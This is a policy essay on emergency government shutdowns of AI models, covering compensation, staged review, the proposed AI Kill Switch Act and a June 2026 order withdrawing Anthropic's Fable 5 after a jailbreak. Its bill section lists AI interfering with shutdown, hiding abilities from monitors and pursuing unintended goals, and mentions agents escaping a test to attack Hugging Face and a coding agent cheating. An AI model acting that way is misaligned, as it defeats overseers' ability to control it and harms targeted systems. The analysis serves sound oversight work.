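When a regulator stops a model as a precaution, the whole public becomes safer, but the developer and its customers bear the cost. Compensating them out of taxes spreads that cost over the people who benefit. It also answers the complaint that a majority can impose an expensive precaution on one company it dislikes without paying for it.

Compensation can also make officials more careful about how they stop a system. Suppose a regulator could deal with a suspected danger by blocking one function, which would cost the developer $5 million, or by withdrawing the whole model, which would cost it $50 million. The two measures would be equally safe. If the regulator never pays for either, it may choose withdrawal because that is easier to order and enforce. If it might have to compensate the developer, it has a reason to choose the cheaper measure.

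A promise of payment might even lead developers to report dangers sooner. A developer that discovers an alarming ability in its own model currently risks losing revenue by reporting it. That risk is smaller if the government will cover the loss when the alarm proves false.

### Does paying deter stops?

An agency that has to pay for its mistakes may order fewer stops, including warranted ones. American pesticide law offers some evidence. From 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to compensate the owners of any pesticide that it suspended and then banned. Ferguson and Gray (1989), in *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, report that claims over two pesticides came to more than $30 million, when the EPA's whole pesticide programme had an annual budget of about $60 million. They expected a third pesticide, dinoseb, to cost up to $40 million more. The EPA also had to dispose of banned stocks,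 and Representative Mike Synar complained that the cost was delaying action against other unsafe pesticides.

In 1988 Congress ended most of these payments. Ferguson, a lawyer for the pesticide industry's association, and Gray, an EPA lawyer, write that some supporters of the change were mainly concerned that the cost of the payments might discourage the agency from regulating aggressively.

This shows that a budget charge can grow large enough to threaten an agency's work, but not that the EPA ever left a dangerous pesticide on sale to save money. The agency suspended dinoseb in 1986, after the trouble with the earlier claims had begun, and most of those claims were eventually paid from outside its operating budget. Unlike compensation for unneeded stops, the pesticide scheme also paid out when the EPA had confirmed its suspicions and banned the product for good. A scheme limited to false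 alarms would probably cost less, but it would charge the agency for every false alarm and give it no credit for preventing disasters.

British judges have taken the deterrent effect seriously without much evidence for it. A private claimant who asks a court to freeze someone's assets must usually promise to pay for any loss if the order proves unjustified. In the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* (2013), Barclays, which held accounts for a company under investigation, argued that the financial regulator should give the same promise to third parties. According to Casemine, Barclays said this would make regulators take more care before seeking drastic interim measures. The court unanimously held that public authorities should not generally have to make the promise, because fear for public funds might inhibit officials from doing their duty.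 It was less worried about a limited promise to cover third parties' costs.

Both sides in *Sinaloa* were describing the same effect. A regulator that fears having to pay will be both more careful and more reluctant to act, and a court can't order it to be only more careful.

### Limits on payment

The 1988 pesticide reform removed the financial deterrent to bans by taking compensation out of the EPA's budget. Under the EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988), farmers and other end users kept an automatic right to compensation, but the money now came from the Judgment Fund, a Treasury account for claims against the government. The change also removed the EPA's financial reason to consider how much a ban would cost. A shutdown scheme could compromise by charging the oversight body a small share of the compensation. On a $50 million loss, a 5 per cent share would be $2.5 million, which officials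 would notice but which need not close their testing programme.

Capping payments would also leave the developer with part of the loss and make the bill easier to predict. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnities* section, a payment for a banned pesticide covers what the owner paid for it, up to its market value. When the EPA banned the weedkiller DCPA in 2024, it told farmers that they could not claim for transport or for crops lost because they had no weedkiller to spray. A cap for AI might cover a developer's running costs during a stop but exclude lost profits and any fall in its share price.

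Developers could instead fund the payments through a levy. Since 1988 the pesticide industry has paid fees towards the safety review of its own older products, although these fees don't fund compensation. Suppose an oversight body stops four models a year at a cost of $50 million each, and three of the stops prove unneeded. Refunding half the cost of those three would take $75 million a year, or 0.15 per cent of the revenue of an industry with sales of $50 billion. Competitors, who may gain customers when a model goes offline, would contribute. Careful developers would object to paying for careless ones, so the levy might have to be higher for companies with poor safety records, as insurance premiums are.

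That objection is stronger when the developer created the danger. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1988) called the old pesticide payments a "government insurance policy for marketing defective products". A developer that expected full compensation might release a model before finishing its tests, since it would keep the profits if all went well and be compensated if the government intervened. The usual reply is to refuse payment to anyone at fault. The British consumer law did this, and American law still denies compensation to a pesticide producer that knew of a disqualifying problem and kept selling without telling the EPA.

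A fault rule moves the argument to whether the developer was at fault. Krikorian notes that Anthropic described the flaw behind the June 2026 order as a narrow one that other public models shared, while David Sacks said that the company had refused to fix it. Under a compensation scheme, millions of dollars could depend on which of them was right, and someone would have to examine the company's conduct as closely as a court examines an agency's. The rule would also need to protect developers that report dangers promptly, or it would no longer encourage such reports.

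Congress's distinction between farmers and pesticide producers could avoid some of this. Farmers, who rarely know about a product's hidden dangers, are automatically entitled to compensation, while producers are paid only if Congress specifically approves the money. Sellers must also refund buyers for banned stock unless they warned them in writing at the time of sale that they would not give refunds. A similar rule for AI would let a hospital recover what it had paid for a model it could no longer use, whether or not the developer was to blame. The developer would have to ask the legislature for its own compensation.

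## Fourth position: act first, then review more strictly as time passes

The fourth position applies a stricter standard the longer a stop lasts, whereas the first three apply the same standard throughout. In the first hours, the oversight body needs only an honest belief that there is a serious danger, even if its evidence is thin. Within days, it must give the developer written reasons. After a few weeks, it must support the stop with tested evidence or let it lapse.

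American courts treat emergency orders this way. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the applicant shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order expires after at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. To keep the restriction in place longer, the applicant must notify the other side and show that it will probably win the case, and to make the restriction permanent, it must win.

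### Why the standard should become stricter

A long stop costs more than a short one, but that alone doesn't justify stricter review. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. If it is, leaving it running would cause $20 million of harm a day on average, while stopping it costs the developer and its users $1 million a day. Each day of the stop prevents an expected $2 million of harm at a cost of $1 million, so the thirtieth day is as worthwhile as the first.

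The difference is in what the oversight body could have found out by then. Suppose a three-day test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. If the body runs the test and releases a safe model, the expected cost of the stop over 30 days, in millions of dollars, is:

3 × 1 + 0.1 × 27 × 1 = 5.7

If the body never runs the test and keeps the model offline, the cost is $30 million. Both approaches prevent all the harm, so keeping the model offline without testing wastes an expected $24.3 million. The body had to act on a guess on the first day, but by the thirtieth it could have had the test result.

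A reviewer should therefore become stricter about how well the body has investigated, but not necessarily about how likely the danger must be. A 10 per cent risk that remains after competent testing may still justify a stop. The required probability should rise only if each further day of shutdown does more harm than the last, as it often does. A hospital can go back to paper for a day, but a small company that built its product on the model may not survive a month without it.

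### Deadlines and the burden of proof

A deadline makes the body investigate instead of leaving the matter open. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can order a polluter to stop at once when there is no time to go to court, but Perez notes that such an order lasts at most 60 days. To keep the order in force longer, the agency must sue before it expires and persuade a judge.

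The burden of proof should also shift. At first, a developer that wants the stop lifted has to show that the officials acted in bad faith or had no basis for their fear. Later, the officials have to show that the danger is real. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. When two competent laboratories disagree about whether a model can write working malware, the stop continues if the developer must prove the model safe, but ends if the government must prove it dangerous.

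American censorship law combines deadlines with a burden of proof on the government. In *Freedman v Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to get a board's approval before showing a film. It held that the board must bear the burden of proof and must quickly either approve the film or go to court, and that the court must rule promptly. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recommend similar safeguards for licensing the release of AI models. They also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for a technology that changes this fast.

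### Measures short of a shutdown

Officials can more easily defend an early decision based on thin evidence if the measure is mild. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a scale of responses. If someone finds a narrow way around a model's safeguards, the developer would have to fix it and monitor for further attempts. If the model gives moderate help to people trying to misuse it, the government could restrict access and require better logging. If a model has a highly dangerous ability and users can get around its safeguards, the government would temporarily restrict the model. It would issue emergency orders only for acute threats to national security.

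Regulators of other software already use mild measures. In 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over a driver-assistance feature. Perez points out that the "recall" was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and that every car stayed on the road.

An abrupt stop can also create a new danger. In July 2013, a crew parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. After a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off its engine as railway instructions directed, which left nothing to supply air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Officials who shut down a model that helps run a power grid need to know what will take over its work.

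### Conditions for restarting

The orders that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and the Boeing 787 in 2013 had no expiry date. Perez explains that each fleet could fly again once its operators made the repairs that the Federal Aviation Administration required. The 787, which had suffered two battery incidents, needed an approved change to its battery system. The 737 MAX needed new software and new pilot training, and was grounded for 20 months.

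Regulators let both fleets fly again before the accident investigators had finished. Ethiopia published its final report on the second 737 MAX crash in December 2022, two years after American regulators cleared the aircraft to fly. A regulator can often establish that a repair works before anyone has explained everything that went wrong.

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on the government, while a restart condition puts it on the developer. An order that expires after 30 days ends even if nobody has fixed the model, but one that lasts until the developer fixes the model may never end. An order can also use both in sequence, so that the government must first prove the danger by a deadline and, if it does, the developer must then prove that it has dealt with the danger. The restart condition has to be specific, such as refusing 99 per cent of attempts to use a known attack, because a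 developer can't show that a model is "safe".

### An inquiry that does not assign blame

Civil aviation separates finding causes from punishing people. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Lawyers in a suit for damages can use the facts its investigators collected as evidence, but not its conclusions.

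The rules rest on the idea that people tell investigators more when the answers won't end their careers. After an AI system is stopped, an investigator would want to know who first noticed the problem, how long the warning took to reach someone with the power to act, and whether a lesser measure would have worked. An engineer who ignored the first alarm is the best source on why it was easy to ignore. The same inquiry can cover a failure to stop a system, which a court may never examine because there is no order to challenge.

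An inquiry of this kind is badly suited to cases of pretext. If a minister stopped a model to punish its developer, the public needs someone to say so, but that is a finding of blame, so a court would have to deal with it separately.

The investigators also need to be independent of the body that ordered the stop, because that body's mistakes may be among the causes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a Department of Homeland Security panel partly modelled on the aviation board, published a severe report on Microsoft's security in 2024. In January 2025 the department dismissed the panel's members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks.

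### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The U.S. *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency power over AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the technical ability to shut their systems down.

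The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. The other kinds do not require harm, and include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

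Read literally, this trigger could cover a coding agent that cheats on a task, since nobody intended it to cheat. But it would not cover a model that has done nothing yet, even if tests showed that anyone could use it to design a pathogen. The bill does mention "credible risk" in a passage on what the Secretary should consider when writing rules. These rules could require companies to be *able* to slow a system down, disable one of its functions or move its users to an earlier version when an incident seems likely, but they would not let the Secretary order any of this before an incident.

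The sponsors wanted to deal with two recent events. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the hacking abilities that led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The bill might not have applied to either. It covers incidents, and a dangerous ability is not an incident. The Hugging Face attack may not count either, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment,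 but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

After an incident, the Secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", up to a full shutdown. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, and warn users where it can. After a hearing, a company that defied an order could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

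The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill does not set a standard of review. The court would probably apply the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test, but it might have little reasoning to review, because the Secretary would not have to give the company written reasons, and a refusal by silence would contain none. Under *Chenery*, the court could not supply reasons for the Secretary, so it might cancel a sound order because nobody had explained it. The bill requires only one explanation, a report to Congress, and sets no deadline for it.

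The order also has no expiry date. On the fourth view this is the most serious gap, because the first decision, made in an emergency, would have the same force a year later. The bill doesn't give the company a way to restart either. If engineers fix the fault in the third week, the 48-hour period for reconsideration will be long over. The company could still ask the Secretary to lift the order, but the Secretary wouldn't have to answer.

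Nobody would receive compensation, even if the Secretary was wrong about the incident. Only the company that received the order, not its customers, can petition the D.C. Circuit.

The press release says that preserved records would help people learn from failures, but the bill assigns no one to study them. The audits it requires would check only whether the company had obeyed. The department that gave the order would also write the report to Congress, and information from the company would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. That secrecy might encourage companies to be frank, as it does in aviation, but aviation investigators publish what they learn.

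Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026) that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. This bill does identify who decides, but when a shutdown would be justified depends heavily on how a court would read "loss-of-control scenario", the bill's term for a system that pursues an unintended goal.

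The bill has not moved since its introduction. In late November 2026 it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

Two other Senate proposals take different approaches. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, a power that H.R. 9917 lacks.

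### An emergency power with deadlines

Rasser, who works at the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, published an alternative in War on the Rocks on the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Under this proposal, Congress would create an independent agency to review powerful models before release and give it a narrow emergency power. If faced with a credible and acute threat, the agency would spend up to 72 hours checking the claim and could then impose a temporary order. Independent experts would test the evidence, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days.

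| | AI Kill Switch Act | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **When the government can act** | After a covered incident | After a 72-hour review of an acute threat |
| **Written reasons** | In a report to Congress, with no deadline | Within 30 days |
| **Independent test of the evidence** | Not required | Required for a restriction to continue |
| **Expiry** | None | The order lapses if the government misses a deadline |
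| **Compensation** | None | None |

Rasser's plan is much closer to the fourth view, and it lets the government act before anyone is hurt, but it is slower at the start. An agent already attacking a hospital could do a lot of damage in 72 hours, whereas the Secretary under H.R. 9917 could order it offline as soon as the consultations were over. A statute could include both powers, with an immediate order for incidents under way and a short review for dangers that have only been demonstrated.

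Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would check one specific claim against results it already holds from its review before release. The agency would need enough staff to do this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body and the proposed core of the new agency, has carried out more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 employees.

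The automatic lapse could also end a worthwhile stop just because the testers fell behind. In the earlier example, each day of the stop prevented an expected $2 million of harm at a cost of $1 million, so the public would lose an expected net $1 million for each day without it. The Clean Air Act's rule is better here because it lets the agency ask a judge for more time. The judge could require a date for the test and a milder measure until then.

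### How staged review can fail

Early deference may become permanent. The officials who decide whether to extend a shutdown are usually the ones who ordered it, and ending it might look like admitting a mistake. After a few months most users have moved to other products, so fewer people press for a decision. Expiry dates don't always help. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have kept renewing it for more than forty years. A deadline works better if someone else, such as a court, has to approve the extension and the government must prove its case again.

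Short stops have the opposite problem, because they can end before any court rules. In *Hornbeck*, the Interior Department replaced its first drilling moratorium while the appeal was pending. Perez notes that the appeals court then dismissed the appeal as moot, so no higher court decided whether the first moratorium was arbitrary. American courts make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", but the challenger usually has to show that the same thing is likely to happen to it again. A developer that releases a new model every few months might be able to show this, but a customer probably could not.

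If courts never review short shutdowns, the lenient standard for the first hours is the only one that applies to them. An official could take a model offline for three days in the week of its launch, restore it, and never have to explain the decision. An automatic inquiry after every shutdown would at least put the facts on record.

Expiry dates also give both sides a reason to wait. A developer that knows an order will lapse in 30 days may be slow to give testers access to its model. Congress could prevent this by pausing the 30-day period while the developer withholds what the testers need.

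The government could let one order lapse and issue another. Congress could require new evidence for a second order. That rule might have blocked the second drilling moratorium, which relied mostly on old material, but it would also prevent an agency from correcting a justified order that it had explained badly. If the days used under the first order counted towards the second order's limit, the agency could correct its reasons without gaining any time.

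## The June 2026 order against Anthropic, judged by each standard

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline with an order that gave no reasons and had no expiry date. No court ruled on it. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, or from anonymous officials.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to defend their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests likely to help a hacker.

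Anthropic's relations with the government were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

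Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning went against its financial interest, which made the warning more credible.

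One official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., about a day after Jassy had spoken to Bessent. It barred foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had withdrawn the models from everyone, because it couldn't check its users' nationality.

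### The letter and its legal basis

Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy of the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. He explained how to apply, threatened civil and criminal penalties, and said the requirement would last "until further notice", but he did not say why it was necessary.

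Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked, among other things, what tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

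Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation on exports that could serve the military intelligence of specified countries, including Russia and China. But Lutnick's order applied to all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, and he did not identify any military-intelligence use. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had first completed the interagency and public-notice process that the same section requires.

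It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable users only get answers to their requests and never see the model's weights or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology was not enough to count as a release. The department could answer that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about.

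Lawyers disagreed about how strong the government's position was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But Rozenshtein noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

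### Two accounts of the danger

The government explained the order mostly through anonymous officials and posts by David Sacks, a technology adviser to the administration. Sacks presented the order as a last resort. Anthropic gave its side on the evening of the order, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The table also draws on Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), which quotes people close to both sides.

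| | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| **The launch** | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and "took the wrong fork" | The government had explicitly approved the launch |
| **The jailbreak** | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It turned up a few minor flaws that were already known |
| **The request to fix it** | Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" | Anthropic did not refuse to resolve the problem |
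| **The order** | "Our hands were tied" | "A misunderstanding" |

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. That suspicion would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. The jailbreak does not explain this, because Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, and Mythos 5's approved users already had fewer safeguards to get past. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls the immediate cause "hotly debated" and mentions another theory, that the order continued the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

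### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington over the weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that the talks had made "significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the terms, and to alter the list of approved users at any time.

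Fable stayed offline for a few more days. A source told Axios that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve its return, although other agencies had already judged it safe. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports Lutnick's explanation that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

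Anthropic used the time to test how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. It reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable had found. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic named could write code that did the same. These included Haiku 4.5, a much smaller Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer.

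Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. As a result, Fable now refuses more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

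These findings favour Anthropic, which published them and was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of close to $1 trillion. Only Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion. Still, anyone with Amazon's report could check the comparison by trying the same requests on the eight models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it, but Anthropic had chosen to show it to her. The tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a skilled attacker might have taken the technique further.

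The withdrawal disrupted users' work. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reports that automated work froze mid-task and companies hurried to switch to competitors, including cheaper Chinese models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, lost access while it was evaluating the models.

### The verdict under the business judgment rule

A court applying the business judgment rule would probably uphold the order. Officials had heard from Amazon, several other companies and Anthropic, so they had asked more questions than the Trans Union directors did before selling their company. They also believed they were dealing with an emergency, which helps excuse a decision made in a day. The lack of written reasons would not matter.

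Anthropic's best argument would be that the government acted in bad faith. One official told Axios, "They screwed us", and Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, publicly celebrated the order. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk. One federal judge has since held that step illegal (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), but a divided appeals court upheld it in a separate case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated" to the June order.

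The officials could have been angry and still acted in good faith if they also honestly feared an attack. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. That suggests the government was concerned about powerful models in general, though it made only a request to OpenAI, before the launch, while it ordered Anthropic to act after its model had launched.

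The court would still need to know what the officials had read. If someone with technical knowledge studied Amazon's report before Lutnick signed the letter, the decision was informed. If the officials relied only on Jassy's description by phone, a challenger could argue gross negligence, since Amazon could presumably have sent the report within minutes.

### The verdict under the arbitrary-and-capricious test

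The order would almost certainly have failed the arbitrary-and-capricious test, if that test had applied. Lutnick gave no reasons, and Sacks's later posts could not supply them under *Chenery*.

The government considered a milder measure, since it asked Anthropic to either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. But the deadline was 90 minutes, and training and testing the new classifier took much of the next two weeks, so withdrawal was the only realistic choice. Lutnick could have ordered the company to fix the jailbreak within days and to have Fable refuse a wider range of security questions in the meantime.

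He also did not explain why the order applied to only one company. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argued that the government should treat like cases alike, and so should have been sending letters to other developers with similar models. The UK Supreme Court cancelled the Treasury's order against Bank Mellat partly for this reason. An official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. That may have been true of the model as a whole, but the order rested on what the jailbreak had unlocked, and Anthropic told officials on the day of the order that other models could do the same.

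To decide whether the stop was *warranted*, a reviewer would need the department's file as it stood at 5:21 p.m. The file might contain a serious technical assessment, or intelligence about the group linked to China, that Lutnick chose not to mention. In that case, the order would have been justified but badly explained. If the file held only notes of telephone calls, the order would have been unjustified even if it had been better drafted.

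### The verdict by results

On the public evidence, the stop was probably not needed. The jailbreak gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere, and this matters a great deal to the result. Suppose that the shutdown cost Anthropic and its users $500 million, and that attackers using the jailbreak might have done $10 billion of damage. The shutdown would have been worth ordering if the chance of such an attack was above 5 per cent:

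500 / 10,000 = 0.05

But if attackers could have done 95 per cent of that damage with other models, withdrawing Fable could have prevented at most $500 million of it. The shutdown would then not have been worth its cost even if an attack had been certain.

An outcome reviewer should also count some benefits. Fable came back with a better classifier. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. But Amazon had reported the problem to Anthropic before telling the government, so Anthropic might have fixed it without the order. These commitments show that the government had bargaining power, which it would have had whether or not Fable was dangerous.

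This position lacks a result from someone other than Anthropic. CAISI could supply one by publishing its own comparison of Fable with the weaker models. The reviewer would also want to know whether anyone had used the jailbreak for an attack before 12 June, and how much the shutdown cost. Any compensation for Anthropic would depend on whether it had refused to fix the fault.

### The verdict under staged review

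Staged review at first requires only an honest belief in serious danger, and the order meets that standard. A large cloud company with a strong financial interest in protecting Anthropic had reported a danger, and waiting over the weekend might have given attackers time to find the same jailbreak.

The order fails the requirement that the developer receive written reasons within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only "verbal evidence". In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick described progress but did not explain the original danger or state the conditions for restoring Fable.

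The government lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, well within the 30 that Rasser's proposal would allow. It had already eased its restrictions on Mythos after two weeks. But nothing required officials to do either, and if the talks had failed, the order could have stayed in force for years.

The date when CAISI's testers reached a conclusion is unknown. Trying the same requests on other models should take days at most. If CAISI knew by 17 June that the jailbreak added nothing, the remaining 13 days were hard to justify. If its testers were still finding new ways to extend the technique in the last week of June, the government was right to wait.

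### If the jailbreak had been grave

The verdicts on reasons and results agree in this case, because the order was badly explained and seems to have prevented little. They would differ if the danger had been greater. Suppose the jailbreak had let anyone use Fable to shut down hospital networks, no other model could do this, and criminals were days away from discovering it. If Lutnick had sent the same letter at the same hour, the order would still have been badly explained, but it could have prevented serious harm.

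A reviewer who looked only at results would now praise him, because the stop was needed. A court applying *Chenery* would still find the letter as defective as before. However, American courts sometimes leave a faulty order in force while the agency corrects it, and a judge would have strong reason to do so here.

Whether stopping the model was a good decision depends on what the officials knew. If they had read a report showing that Fable could attack hospitals, they were right to act that evening. If they had heard only that Amazon had found a jailbreak, the stop might still have been warranted, given who was warning them, but much of its success would have been due to luck.

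The letter would have been flawed whether the fault was minor or serious. It barred only foreigners, so even if Anthropic had been able to verify users' citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. It also left out what Anthropic's engineers needed to fix, an omission that matters little when the fault is minor but could lead to deaths when it is serious.

The order could also have met the process standard and failed the outcome standard. If Lutnick had attached Amazon's report, explained why he thought the risk was unique to Fable and promised to review the order in a week, a court would probably have accepted his forecast, even if tests had later shown that Haiku could do the same thing.

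### Why no court decided

Congress has largely exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the functions that officials exercise under the export-control statute "shall not be subject to" the Act's rules on making regulations and holding hearings. They are also exempt from sections 701 to 706, which let people challenge agency action in court and include the arbitrary-and-capricious test, in section 706. The earlier Export Administration Act of 1979 contained a similar exemption, and the National Academies described it as the only major export-control law that did.

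One of the two exceptions concerns civil penalties, so a company might get a formal hearing by defying an order and contesting the fine. But it would risk criminal prosecution in the meantime.

A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the department had no power to make it, but both arguments are hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the argument about power, when made outside the usual review statutes, to a "Hail Mary pass". The challenger has to show that the agency plainly went beyond its authority, and showing that its decision was careless or unexplained is not enough.

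One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not catch up with competitors after falling behind. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction while the case went on.

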